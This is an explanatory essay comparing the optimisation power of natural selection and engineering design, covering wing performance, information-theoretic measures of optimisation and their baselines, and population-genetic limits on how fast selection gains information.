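# Comparing the optimisation power of natural selection and deliberate design

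## What is being compared, and the concepts needed

Natural selection and deliberate design both produce complicated working things, such as eyes, wings and engines, that chance alone would almost never produce. Natural selection changes a population over generations because some inherited differences lead to more offspring than others. In deliberate design, people look for an arrangement of parts that will perform a function they want. Both are optimisation processes, which are processes that reliably produce outcomes ranking high on some ordering, whether or not a mind directs them. Comparing them in numbers requires some concepts from population genetics, information theory and engineering.

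### A bird's wing and an aircraft's wing

Wings are a convenient example because biologists and engineers measure them in similar ways. A common measure is the glide ratio, the distance a flyer covers for each metre of height it loses. In real flights, sailplanes have a glide ratio of about 25, hang gliders about 10 and paragliders about 8.5, according to *From random walks to thermal rides*. For birds, researchers often give the ratio of lift to drag, which equals the glide ratio in a steady glide. *The influence of flight style on the aerodynamic properties of avian wings* cites values between 10 and 12.6 for birds trained to fly in wind tunnels. In *How did extinct giant birds and pterosaurs fly?*, Goto, Yoda and colleagues (2022) calculated maximum glide ratios of 10 to 17 for four extinct giants, two birds and two pterosaurs.

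On this measure the designers are ahead by a factor of roughly two. But the measure leaves out most of what a bird does with its wing. Harvey, de Croon and colleagues (2023) explain in *Lessons from natural flight for aviation* that aircraft engineers made much of their progress by separating three functions, using a rigid wing for lift, an engine for thrust, and separate surfaces for control. A bird's wing does all three jobs at once. Animals and aircraft also cover different ranges of size. The largest aircraft have far greater wingspans than any animal has ever had, and no aircraft is as small as a featherwing beetle, whose wings span about a millimetre.

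The glide ratios compare finished wings. One could also ask how rare such wings are among all the shapes that might have arisen, which is the idea behind measuring optimisation power as an improbability. Or one could ask how many trials each wing took, where a trial is one candidate made and tested: an organism, a prototype, a simulation run or a training episode. The designers seem to have needed far fewer trials. According to NASA's history of the Wright brothers' wind tunnel, they tested between one and two hundred model wings, while birds have been reproducing and dying since before the end of the Cretaceous, 66 million years ago. But the Wrights also had data from Otto Lilienthal, who built gliders after studying storks, so they started with some of what selection had already achieved.

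### Variation, inheritance and selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions: individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Natural Selection*). In Darwin's own example, wolves with longer legs catch more prey and leave more young, which inherit the longer legs. Over many generations, this process can turn a light-sensitive patch into an eye.

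Modern biologists follow the process through genes. A gene variant, or allele, is one of the alternative forms a gene can take. Fitness is the expected number of offspring of an organism or genotype. The word "expected" matters, because a well-built animal that lightning kills had high fitness and bad luck. Take a gene with two variants, A and a, in a species whose members each carry two copies. Let p be the share of A among all copies and q the share of a, and write w for the fitness of each combination. In the simplest model the share of A in the next generation is

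p′ = (w_AA·p² + w_Aa·pq) / (w_AA·p² + 2·w_Aa·pq + w_aa·q²)

The lower line is the average fitness of the population. If A starts at 10 per cent and the three fitnesses are 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, one generation raises A to about 10.9 per cent. A reaches fixation when every member of the population carries only A. But if animals with one copy of each variant have the highest fitness, the shares settle at an intermediate point. Selection then acts in every generation without changing the population, so a measure that counts only change would be zero.

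Genetic drift and recombination also affect the outcome. Drift is chance change in how common gene variants are. In a population of ten wolves, a useful variant that only one wolf carries disappears if a falling tree kills that wolf before it breeds. Recombination reshuffles parents' genes in their offspring, so one animal can inherit two useful variants that arose in different ancestors. Without it, both would have to arise in the same line of descent.

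### Blind variation and model-guided proposals

Biologists call variation blind, or undirected, when the chance of a mutation does not depend on whether it would help the organism. Some blind mutations can still be more likely than others. Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, points out that some regions of a genome mutate more often than others, that ultraviolet light raises the mutation rate, and that a mutation from one variant to another may be more common than the reverse. All of this is compatible with blindness, as long as no mutation is more common because it is more useful.

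A designer's proposals don't meet that condition. An engineer draws a certain wing because the engineer expects it to fly, so the considerations that will later decide whether the design survives have already influenced it. Kronfeldner calls this coupling and treats it as a matter of degree. Variation is undirected when there is no coupling, while complete coupling would mean that every proposal succeeded and selection eliminated nothing. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, describes an idea by its initial probability, its final usefulness, and how much the thinker knew beforehand about that usefulness. Mutations arise without any such prior knowledge.

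The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that creative thought, like natural selection, is blind. He later explained that he meant only that thinkers do not know in advance whether an idea is worthwhile. Hardly anyone disputes this weaker claim, but it does not settle how well thinkers direct their ideas toward a solution.

The Wright brothers' wind tunnel work shows how designers can use a model of the problem to decide which candidates to propose. Their 1901 glider developed only a third of the lift they had calculated from Lilienthal's data. They therefore built a tunnel and two balances, ran quick tests on their models, and chose about 30 for detailed study, changing one feature of the shape at a time. Their 1902 glider flew much better. Cone (2002) notes in *Testing Lilienthal Mechanical Math Demonstrations* that they had never tested its wing in the tunnel. Apparently they used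 the trials to learn how lift and drag vary with shape, then chose a new shape based on what they had learned instead of just copying the best-performing model.

### Cases in between

Much of what people do to improve things lies somewhere between mutation and the drawing board.

| Process | Source of new candidates | What decides which ones survive |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Undirected mutation, recombination | Survival and reproduction |
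| Breeding | Undirected mutation, recombination | The breeder's choice of parents |
| Evolutionary algorithm | Random changes and recombination in software | A score that a programmer wrote |
| Training a neural network | Small changes calculated from the score | The same score |
| Engineering design | Proposals from a model of the problem | Calculation, tests, customers |

Breeders take over selection but leave variation as they find it. Evolutionary algorithms imitate both variation and selection in a computer, and programmers have used them to produce unusual satellite antennas. Training a neural network (a program with a very large number of adjustable values) is harder to classify. The usual method, gradient descent, computes which direction of change in each value would reduce the error on a batch of examples, then moves all the values slightly in those directions. In Kronfeldner's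 terms, variation and selection are tightly coupled, because the same score is used to judge the network and to generate the changes. Yet the procedure needs no understanding of the task, and it shows only which small changes would help, not whether a very different design would be better.

Castle, Stock and Gorochowski (2024), in *Engineering is evolution*, put all such methods on one spectrum. They characterise a method by how many variants it tests at once and how many cycles it runs, and call the product of these two numbers its exploratory power. Their example is a promoter, a short stretch of DNA that starts the reading of a gene and has about 10^60 possible sequences. Pure trial and error would need to test them all to find the best, while an imaginary oracle with complete knowledge would need one attempt. Laboratory evolution that starts from an imperfect promoter can reach a satisfactory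 one by testing hundreds or thousands of variants, and a traditional designer needs only a few.

Castle and colleagues conclude that design and evolution are the same process. They disagree with Kronfeldner less than this suggests, because their spectrum runs from little prior knowledge to a great deal, and prior knowledge is what couples proposals to success. For a numerical comparison, the important point is that somebody, or some earlier process, had to do the work of acquiring that knowledge, and a count of the designer's own prototypes leaves that work out.

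### Bits, entropy and relative entropy

Information theory provides a common unit, the bit, which is the information that halves the number of equally likely possibilities. A fair coin toss yields one bit, and naming one of the four letters of DNA yields two. Hitting a one-in-a-million target takes about 20 bits, and specifying one particular sequence of 100 DNA letters takes 200. But Castle and colleagues report that about one in ten random sequences of that length shows some promoter activity, so finding any working promoter takes only a little more than 3 bits.

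Entropy measures the average uncertainty about an outcome, taking into account that possibilities are usually not equally likely: H = −Σ p·log₂ p, summed over the probabilities p of all the outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has none. In *The Use of Information Theory in Evolutionary Biology*, Adami (2011) works through the example of position 28 in a transfer RNA, a molecule that cells use to build proteins. Among 33 sequences from the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, 17 have a C at that position, 6 a T, 5 an A and 5 a G. The entropy is 1.765 bits, against 2 bits if all four letters were equally common. With 33 sequences the estimate is rough, and entropy estimates from small samples tend to be too low.

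Relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution departs from another: D = Σ p·log₂(p/q), where p is the observed probability of an outcome and q its probability under the baseline. The baseline is the distribution expected without the optimisation process. If the baseline makes all four letters equally likely, the relative entropy at position 28 is 2 − 1.765 = 0.235 bits. If mutation alone would instead produce C 40 per cent of the time and each other letter 20 per cent, the relative entropy falls to about 0.04 bits, although the molecules are the same.

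The same unit works for engineering. Beal (2015), in *Bridging the Gap*, considers a chain of five enzymes that a biologist wants to install in a cell, with ten choices for each of two control elements per enzyme, and any order and orientation allowed. That makes 3.8 × 10^13 configurations, or 45.1 bits. Learning that one control element should lie in the upper half of its range gains 1 bit. Adding insulators, which make order and orientation irrelevant, gains almost 12. Screening ten billion arbitrary combinations gains 0.0004 bits, assuming that the screen finds no solution and the biologist uses the results only to rule out the combinations tested. A biologist who fitted a model to the results would learn far more, and developing the insulators also took earlier experiments. Even so, the calculation shows why a guided proposal can narrow the search as much as a very large number of blind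 ones.

### Evaluation functions, targets and proxies

Every optimisation process needs an evaluation function, a test or score that separates better candidates from worse and determines which ones the process keeps. The target is the quality the selector wants. Often measuring the target directly is impossible or too expensive, so people use a proxy, a measurable quantity in its place. The Wright brothers wanted a machine that would carry a person through the air under control, and as a proxy they measured lift and drag on small pieces of bent steel in a wind tunnel.

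Natural selection has no selector who wants anything, so it has no target in this sense, and a biologist who wants to measure organisms against one has to supply it. Walters, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical morphospace reveals mixed optimisation of the avian wing planform*, computed how a grid of theoretical wing outlines would perform and placed the outlines of 1,139 living birds on the grid. One of their measures was aspect ratio, the square of the wingspan divided by the wing's area, which they used as a proxy for energy-efficient long-distance flight. Albatrosses and other marine soarers were only about 65 per cent similar to the best computed shape. Hummingbirds reached about 85 per cent on a measure of agility, and many songbirds were far from the optimum on every measure.

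The albatross's low score shows that its wings do not maximise aspect ratio, but it does not show that selection has done little to optimise them. Very long, thin wings make take-off and landing difficult without wind, and an albatross must land to nest. Other birds use their wings for courtship display as well as flight. The study also considers only the flat outline of a fully spread wing, a shape that a flapping bird holds for a small part of each beat.

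### Questions for any comparison

The comparison matters for the long-term future because people use evolution's record to judge how hard intelligence is to build and how fast designed systems could improve. If natural selection needed an immense number of trials to produce human brains, engineers may need immense computing power, or selection may just have been inefficient. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky takes the second view in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, arguing that selection takes millions of years to produce complex new designs, while programmers can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. He adds that roughly constant selection on human ancestors does not seem to have needed exponentially more time for each further improvement. He concedes that all this is reasoning by analogy, which at best supports qualitative predictions. Any forecast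 of machine intelligence that starts from evolution has to include an estimate, stated or not, of what selection achieved and the resources it used.

Anyone who offers such a figure should be able to answer four questions.

How improbable an outcome is depends on the baseline. A car is extremely improbable as a random arrangement of atoms, but much less so as a random arrangement of car parts. In biology, even the set of possibilities is in dispute. Erwin (2017), in *The topology of evolutionary novelty and innovation in macroevolution*, objects that treating evolution as a search through a fixed space ignores how evolution creates new spaces.

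The ranking of two processes by optimisation power can depend on whether that power is measured in bits per generation, per year or per trial. If a million bacteria divide every hour, one hour contains one generation and a million trials.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, proposes dividing optimisation power by the resources used. The reason, according to a commenter on the essay, is that the best method is usually to try everything if nobody counts evaluations or time. The resources needed for each trial also vary enormously. According to *Bioengineering hybrid artificial life*, evolutionary searches that have to make and test real biological sequences use orders of magnitude more resources than searches in simulation.

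Natural selection and deliberate design differ in what they test a candidate against. An organism faces weather, predators, disease and rivals together, and its number of offspring does not show which of them mattered. Designers can test properties separately, as the Wright brothers did when they measured lift and drag with their wind-tunnel balances, but those measurements did not show how the finished glider would behave in a gust.

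## Choosing a measure and a baseline

Most attempts to express optimisation power in bits start from or react to the measure Yudkowsky proposed in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It requires a list of possible outcomes, a ranking of them, and a baseline that gives each one a probability. The arithmetic is short, and nearly all the disagreement is about the inputs, especially the baseline.

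### How the measure works

Take the outcome that the process achieved, and find every outcome that ranks at least as high, including the achieved one. Add up the probabilities that the baseline gives them. The optimisation power is minus the base-2 logarithm of the total:

optimisation power = −log₂ P(outcome at least as good as the one achieved)

If all outcomes are equally likely, P is the fraction of outcomes at least as good as the one reached. Two outcomes out of eight are at least as good as the second best, so P is 1/4 and reaching the second best takes 2 bits. Reaching the best of a million takes 19.9 bits.

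A measure that ranks outcomes must account for ties. Alex Altair's *Draft introduction to optimization* (2023) ranks the results of three coin flips by their number of heads. Three heads score 3 bits, but two heads score only 1 bit because four of the eight possible sequences contain at least two heads. One head scores 0.19 bits and no heads score zero. Altair measures change by subtracting the starting score from the final score, so going from one head to three is worth 2.8 bits.

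In *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), Stuart Armstrong asked what "a million random tries" means in descriptions of this measure. Matching a one-in-a-million outcome by drawing at random from the baseline takes a million tries on average, but a run of exactly a million tries has a 37 per cent chance of failing. Even a single random draw from a long ranking scores 1.44 bits on average, so a single score of one or two bits is not evidence of optimisation.

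### What the baseline does to the number

Suppose a design has twenty yes-or-no features and only one of the 1,048,576 combinations gives the best result. If the baseline treats all combinations as equally likely, finding the best one is worth 20 bits. Now suppose the baseline is an apprentice who gets each feature right nine times out of ten. The apprentice finds the best combination about 12 per cent of the time, so the same achievement is worth only 3 bits. The design and the ranking haven't changed. The 17-bit difference comes from the apprentice's training, which is now part of the baseline.

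The score also depends on which possibilities are counted. Adding ten features that no maker would get wrong, such as whether to fill the fuel tank with sand, raises the score against equally likely combinations from 20 bits to 30. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay complained that the measure seems to depend on the size of the problem space more than on anything else, which is largely true with a uniform baseline. A baseline that gives almost no probability to mistakes like sand in the fuel tank removes the inflation, but then someone has to justify the probabilities.

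Altair's example is a rocket that carries samples from another planet back to Earth. One baseline treats the samples as equally likely to end up anywhere in a volume of space that contains both planets. A narrower one includes only outcomes that release the same amount of energy, and a still narrower one includes only orbits of that energy that pass through the launch site. Each narrower baseline assumes more knowledge and makes the safe return less surprising. The choice depends on what one wants to measure against, so Altair does not call any of these baselines correct.

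"Without the optimisation process" is also hard to define. In *Mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012), Altair asks whether the matter that makes up the optimiser should be missing, or present but inactive, and what counts as inaction. One commenter suggested replacing the optimiser's output with random noise. Altair objected that a car with random controls jerks around and hits things, while a car that does nothing stays still. A mediocre driver looks excellent compared with random controls, but might look worse than a stationary car if the aim is to avoid damage.

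For natural selection, the same commenter proposed two baselines that a biologist could use. The first is a random strand of DNA. For the second, the biologist takes the mutations that arose in a population over some period and compares the real population, which kept some and lost others, with imaginary populations that kept a random subset. Ten mutations allow 1,024 such subsets. If only four of them, including the real one, would make the population at least as fit as it is, selection achieved 8 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. The two baselines suit very different questions, and designers face a similar choice.

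| Baseline | What the bits give credit for |
|---|---|
| Random DNA of the same length | Everything useful in the genome, however old |
| The same mutations, kept or lost at random | Selection during the chosen period |
| A random arrangement of parts | All the knowledge behind a design, including the inherited part |
| Small random changes to last year's model | What the latest designers added |

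A comparison that takes the first row for a bird and the last row for an aircraft would favour natural selection by an enormous margin, and the margin would come from the choice of rows. (For a whole population, relative entropy can take the place of a single ranked outcome, but it needs a baseline as well.)

*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as one that moves predictably from a wide range of starting points to a small set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way. Applying this definition doesn't require imagining the world without the optimiser. Builders on a site meet the definition, because if someone removes a wall at night, they rebuild it the next day. The definition captures reliability, which Yudkowsky's measure cannot show when applied to one finished house. But "wide" and "small" compare the sizes of two sets of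 configurations, so anyone who wants a number still has to decide how to count configurations. The definition also covers a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley.

### Choosing the ranking after the fact

Whatever sequence thirty coin tosses produce, a mind that had wanted exactly that sequence would have achieved 30 bits of optimisation. Yudkowsky raises this problem and answers it with message length. Crediting a mind with a goal requires describing the goal, and the description must save more bits in predicting events than it uses. Specifying a random sequence of thirty tosses takes 30 bits, so assuming a mind that wanted it explains nothing. "All heads" takes far fewer bits to specify, so a run of thirty heads would be evidence that something favoured heads.

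The danger is greater with organisms than with machines. An aircraft company usually writes down what it wants before building it, whereas a biologist picks a ranking for wings after seeing which wings exist. For example, ranking birds by their resemblance to albatrosses guarantees that albatrosses score extremely well. A ranking chosen for an independent reason, such as glide ratio or number of surviving offspring, avoids most of this problem because it is short to state and other people could have chosen it without looking at the albatross.

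### Rare outcomes and valuable outcomes

Armstrong mainly objects that the measure reflects how hard a solution is to find by chance, not how good it is. A machine might find a solution ten thousand bits rarer than the best human one but only slightly better, and Armstrong sees no reason to fear such a machine.

Several people replied that the definition should behave this way. If a vastly rarer solution is barely better, the problem leaves little room for improvement. One of them imagined a task in which every solution has a value between 0 and 1 and half of all solutions reach at least 0.99. A single bit gets a searcher to 0.99, and a hundred more bits cannot add more than 0.01. This is a sound defence of the definition, but those who make it also concede Armstrong's practical point that many more bits can mean little improvement in performance. If a sailplane wing with a glide ratio of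 50 were a thousand times rarer than one with 49.9, it would score about ten more bits, but a pilot would hardly notice the difference. A figure in bits should therefore appear next to the performance in its ordinary unit.

A ranking of states also cannot settle which of two uncertain results is better. *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* (2024) compares one agent that reaches the best state half the time and the third best otherwise with another that reaches the second best 99 per cent of the time and the fourth best otherwise. With eight equally likely states, Yudkowsky's measure gives the first agent a higher average score, about 2.2 bits against 2.0, but averaging the scores treats bits as if they measured value. If the third best state is a crash and the second best is a safe landing, most people would prefer the second agent.

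### Measures that use a utility function

The obvious remedy is to use a utility function, which gives every outcome a number to show how much better one is than another. Its zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, and a good measure of optimisation should not depend on them, but this is difficult to achieve. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 forum post by mattmacdermott, tries replacing the share of probability with the share of expected utility, counted from the worst possible outcome. The score then depends on what that worst outcome is, even if it has no chance of happening. The post also examines a proposal by John Wentworth that converts utilities into probabilities. Under this proposal, each extra unit of expected utility counts as one extra bit, so doubling the scale of the utility function doubles the number of bits.

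A follow-up, *Optimisation Measures* (mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023), explains why such attempts keep failing. It lists six requirements. The measure should change smoothly and should not depend on the unit or the zero point of the utility function. It should be zero when expected utility has not changed, and should rise whenever expected utility rises. The score for an uncertain result should be the average of the scores of its possible outcomes. The paper proves that any measure that meets all six requirements is just expected utility with some choice of unit and zero.

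Scott Garrabrant's proposed measure drops the averaging requirement. It starts from the default distribution, which describes what would happen without the action. Among all distributions with at least the achieved expected utility, it selects the one closest to the default. The score is that distribution's relative entropy from the default. If a project succeeds half the time by default, raising its chance of success to 75 per cent scores 0.19 bits, making success certain scores 1 bit, and doing nothing scores zero. On Yudkowsky's measure, success scores 1 bit and failure scores zero, so doing nothing scores half a bit on average. Garrabrant's measure is cleaner for judging a policy over many attempts, but it depends just as much on the default distribution.

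A commenter questioned whether more expected utility should always mean more optimisation. Somebody who wants income might earn more from a menial job than from robbing a person at gunpoint and getting away with it, yet the robbery seems harder to do. The reply was that one may want to credit only useful optimisation. Usefulness matters when choosing between actions, but utility already measures it. People comparing natural selection with engineering usually want to know how far each process went beyond what chance or habit would have produced. The improbability measure suits that purpose better, with performance reported separately.

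Both kinds of measure depend on the default distribution. In the discussion of the first post, one participant called finding the right one "the entire problem". For example, getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and a default distribution that reflects this difference must already contain most of what we know about why some tasks are hard.

### Problems that a routine can solve

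By 2008 programmers had written a program that plays provably correct checkers from the starting position. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay concluded that if a routine procedure plays checkers as mechanically as water runs downhill, then playing checkers requires no optimisation power. Another replied that knowing the procedure does not make the result any less a product of optimisation. The formula supports this reply, because perfect play is as improbable against a baseline of random legal moves as it was before anyone wrote the program.

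The objection does show that people silently change the baseline once they know a method. Similarly, Yudkowsky notes that an "obvious" solution hardly impresses a person, even if a chimpanzee might never find it, because people use their own minds as the baseline. He also points out that programmers only had to build Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, once, while the machine had to optimise every game. Since bits from independent tasks add up, a thousand games yield a thousand times the bits of one game. Anyone who credits all of those bits to the programmers should also say that they wrote the program only once. The same applies to a gene that builds a wing in every new bird.

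Improbability also differs from computational difficulty. A commenter on Armstrong's post compared subtraction with the problem of finding values that make a complicated logical formula true. If a random guess is equally likely to solve either problem, a correct answer scores the same number of bits on both, even though a pocket calculator can subtract and the logical problem is, as far as anyone knows, far harder. Armstrong also answered the familiar complaint that trying every possibility gets the best score if time is ignored. He said that the score belongs to a particular system, including its hardware and its deadline, so the same search run for ten minutes and for ten years counts as two systems with separate scores.

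### Active information and the uniform baseline

Robert Marks, William Dembski and Winston Ewert use a closely related quantity to argue for intelligent design, the view that living things need a designer. In *Introduction to Evolutionary Informatics* (2017) they let p be the chance that one blind guess hits the target, and q the chance that an assisted search does. Active information is the logarithm of the ratio:

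active information = log₂(q/p)

Their simplest example is a lock with ten wheels, each numbered 0 to 9. Guessing the combination blindly has a difficulty of 33.2 bits. If the locksmith reveals that the combination uses only 1s, 2s and 3s, 15.8 bits remain, so the hint supplies 17.4 bits of active information. Bad advice can make this figure negative. There is nothing wrong with the quantity itself, and it is useful for comparing two methods on one task. By the same formula, the apprentice with the twenty features has 17 bits of active information.

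To argue for design, the book adds Bernoulli's principle of insufficient reason, treating all possibilities as equally likely when nothing is known about a search. Blind search then fails on any problem of realistic size. For example, a 28-character line from *Hamlet*, with 27 characters to choose from, is one of about 10^40 possibilities, which is equivalent to 133 bits. The book therefore argues that a successful search must have drawn on some source of information. In computer models of evolution, it traces that information to the programmers' choices, and it concludes that "all current models of evolution require information from an external designer".

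The argument depends heavily on its first step, the assumption of equal probabilities. Molecules are not equally likely in nature, though equal probabilities may be a reasonable way to express ignorance about them. Chemistry favours some over others, and offspring closely resemble their parents, so evolution never samples whole genomes uniformly. The book itself notes in a footnote that active information "need not use a uniform distribution as a baseline" and compares it to decibels, where the reference level can be chosen freely. A large number of bits therefore shows only that the search differs from the chosen reference, not where the difference came from.

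There is also more than one uniform baseline. The book discusses a peg-jumping puzzle with fifteen holes, in which the player tries to finish with a single peg. Four million simulated games with random legal moves succeeded 0.7 per cent of the time, which makes success worth 7.15 bits. But 15 of the 32,768 possible arrangements of pegs have a single peg, so if every arrangement is equally likely, the same success is worth 11.1 bits. Both baselines are uniform, one over moves and the other over arrangements. The economist John Maynard Keynes used Bertrand's paradox to make this kind of objection to Bernoulli's principle. The chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on whether one picks the chord's endpoints, its distance from the centre or its midpoint at random.

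Blind search for the line from *Hamlet* also leaves out feedback on partial success. If a test reports how many characters are correct, someone who changes one character at a time needs at most 729 trials. Marks and his co-authors would reply that whoever wrote the test supplied the information, and they are right about a program with a fixed target sentence. There is similar feedback in nature because partly working structures often help an organism somewhat, and whether they do depends on physics and ecology. Marks and his co-authors extend their argument to nature by claiming that an environment able to guide evolution towards human complexity is unimaginably improbable, or would need careful design. That claim requires a probability distribution over environments, and nobody has a well-founded one.

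David Thomas, a critic of intelligent design, published an evolutionary algorithm and challenged opponents to identify the code that slipped the answer into its fitness test. His opponents say they found several sources of active information, and they quote a line that overrides a random number of junction points and always sets it to four, the maximum. They are right that the programmer narrowed the search, but the contribution was small. If every number from zero to four had otherwise been equally likely, fixing it at four can add at most 2.3 bits. It is much easier to show that a programmer contributed something than that the programmer contributed everything, and measuring the contribution in bits can help to tell which is true.

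A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay noted that an outcome can be unlikely without optimisation and still not be evidence of an optimiser. If any optimiser at work would have produced at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome counts against there being one, even though chance alone would do as well only once in 1,024 times. Inferring a designer requires comparing the probability of the evidence given a designer with its probability given natural selection, and a score against blind chance gives neither probability.

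### Stating a figure that others can check

Someone who wants to publish a figure can work through the choices in this order:

1. Name the process and the period, and list what it had at the start: existing genes, parts, data, trained staff.
2. Describe the possible outcomes and how finely they differ. For bird wings, this could be the grid of theoretical outlines on which Walters and colleagues placed real birds.
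3. State the ranking and the reason for it, if possible before looking at the result.
4. Describe the baseline as a procedure that somebody could carry out, such as "keep each mutation or lose it on the toss of a coin".
5. Estimate the share of the baseline at least as good as the result, and explain the estimate, since for real organisms and machines no one can count the cases.
6. Repeat the calculation with a second defensible baseline and print both results, together with the performance in its ordinary unit.

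Published figures often skip a step, and the omission is usually detectable. A figure of two bits per DNA letter for a genome involves no real ranking, because the calculation treats one exact sequence as the only success. Odds of one in 10^40 for a protein or a sentence normally assume both a single target and equal probabilities. If adding absurd alternatives to the list of possible outcomes would increase the figure, the baseline is probably uniform by default and undefended. When different authors score two processes, the starting points in step 1 seldom match.

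The term "optimisation power" can be ambiguous. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) argues that the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses it throughout *Superintelligence* without defining it, except through equally vague terms. Dovetail, a research group that studies optimisation and agency, reserves the phrase for optimisation per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics. Converting a figure of 20 bits in Yudkowsky's sense to a rate in Dovetail's sense requires knowing how long the process took.

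## Estimating how fast natural selection gains information

Since the 1950s, population geneticists have estimated the speed of natural selection, mostly as upper limits per generation. These limits differ enormously. For the same species, one formula gives a limit of about 1 bit per generation and another gives thousands. Most of the disagreement is about whether selection can improve many genes at once, and some comes from different ways of measuring information and the cost of selection.

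### Counting deaths

In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane asked how many organisms must die, or fail to breed, before one gene variant replaces another. Suppose the environment changes so that a rare variant, A, becomes the better one. In the simplest case each organism carries one copy of the gene, and organisms without A have a fitness lower by a small fraction s. When A has a share p, selection removes a fraction s(1 − p) of the population in each generation, and the share of A grows by about s·p(1 − p). Each small step in p therefore takes deaths equal to the step divided by p. Adding up the steps from a starting share p₀ gives

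total selective deaths = ln(1/p₀) × population size

The formula doesn't include the strength of selection, because weaker selection causes fewer deaths per generation but the replacement takes proportionally longer. If A starts at one in 100,000, the deaths add up to 11.5 times the number of organisms in a generation. Organisms with two copies of each gene need more deaths, especially if a single copy of A has little effect, and Haldane settled on 30 as a typical multiple. At that multiple, if selective deaths make up a tenth of each generation, one replacement takes 300 generations. Nunney restates this as a long-term limit on how fast a species can adapt.

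The limit depends on whether the organisms that selection kills would have died anyway. Kimura and Crow, in *Natural selection and gene substitution*, report an objection by the mathematician William Feller, who argued that selection may require far fewer deaths than Haldane calculated, because Haldane neglected the resulting change in the population. Frozen Evolution's *Haldane's dilemma applies only to hard selection* objects on different grounds, distinguishing hard selection, in which an organism with a poor genotype dies whatever its neighbours are like, from soft selection, in which organisms compete for a limited number of places. If 3,000 birds each want a nest on a cliff with room for 1,000, then 2,000 will fail whatever their genes are, and selection affects only which ones.

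Haldane's method also compares the population with the best possible genotype, which becomes misleading when many genes change together. Suppose 1,000 genes each have a good variant that half the population carries and that raises fitness by 1 per cent. An organism with all 1,000 good variants would need about 140 times the average number of offspring, which no mammal could produce. But no such organism exists, and in a well-mixed population of 10,000, the best individual has about 560 good variants and needs only 1.8 times the average number of offspring. All 1,000 good variants can therefore spread at once without any individual needing an impossible number of offspring.

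### From deaths to bits

The geneticist Motoo Kimura turned Haldane's cost into information in 1961. If a variant starts at a share p₀ and ends up in every member of the population, selection has gained

information = log₂(1/p₀)

This is the improbability measure with genetic drift as the baseline, since a variant with no effect on fitness has a probability of fixation equal to its starting share. A new mutation in one of 10,000 organisms (again with one copy of each gene) has a one-in-10,000 chance of fixation under drift alone, so its fixation counts as 13.3 bits.

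Kimura found that the rate of gain is proportional to the load, the loss of fitness that a replacement causes while it is under way. In the simplest case, total selective deaths are ln(1/p₀) times the population size and the information gained is log₂(1/p₀) bits, so each generation's worth of selective deaths yields 1.44 bits. A species that loses a tenth of each generation to selection therefore gains 0.14 bits per generation. At Haldane's slower pace of 300 generations per replacement, the new mutation's 13.3 bits average about 0.04 bits per generation.

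These bits describe the fate of one mutation. The DNA letter it changed still holds at most 2 bits, because over a period long enough for mutations to recur, chance alone would put that letter there about a quarter of the time. The sum of Kimura's figure over many replacements is therefore not the information content of a genome, because the two are measured against different baselines.

### A limit from family size

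Robert Worden derived a limit in 1995 that needs only the size of families. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates it and defends it against a later challenge. The information in question is what the phenotype, meaning the body and behaviour of the organisms, expresses. If half of one species has blue eyes and half brown, while another species has only blue eyes, the second has one more bit. Halving the spread of body weights, from 50 ± 10 kg to 50 ± 5 kg, is also worth one bit. For a species with an average of b offspring per mating pair, Worden's limit is

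long-term gain per generation ≤ log₂(b/2)

Selection can gain at most 1 bit per generation if each pair has four offspring, and 3 bits if each has sixteen. The reason is easiest to see if we ignore sex. In a population of constant size, an average of two out of every b offspring survive. If all the offspring of one type survive, that type's share of the population grows by a factor of b/2 in a generation. With four offspring per pair, the share can at most double, so a type that starts at 1 in 1,024 needs at least ten generations to take over the population, which is a gain of 10 bits.

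The limit applies to all the traits under selection combined, so Worden expects the brain to gain less than 1 bit per generation. It holds only on average over long periods. For example, if a mole species lost its eyes because one gene was switched off, but kept the rest of the genetic instructions for them, its descendants could regain eyes in a few generations.

Worden spent most of the 1995 paper trying to show that sex, recombination and uneven populations do not raise the limit. He conceded that the mathematics was not rigorous, but expected anything overlooked to have only a small effect.

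### MacKay's model with and without recombination

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different result in a 1999 preprint and in chapter 19 of his textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003). In his model, a genome has G positions, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The model therefore assumes additive fitness, meaning that each gene contributes to fitness independently of the others. In every generation the population doubles, and only the fitter half of the offspring breed.

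Without recombination, all new variation comes from mutation. Let f be the fraction of good genes and m the average number of mutations per child. A random change is more likely to hit a good gene than a bad one once f exceeds a half, so mutation lowers the average by m(2f − 1) good genes. Selection raises it again. The fitter half of a bell-shaped distribution lies on average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, and repeated mutation and selection keep the standard deviation near 1.25√m. Multiplying the two gives √m, so the average changes in each generation by about

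gain in good genes = √m − m(2f − 1)

Selection gains information slowly if mutations are too rare to produce much variation, and loses it if they do more damage than selection can remove. At the best mutation rate, the gain per generation is 1/(4(2f − 1)) genes, where f is the fraction of genes that are good. This is half a gene when three quarters of the genes are good, and a quarter of a gene when nearly all are. A species that starts from random genes and always has the best mutation rate would need about G generations to get all G genes right, which is about 1 bit per generation for a genome of any length.

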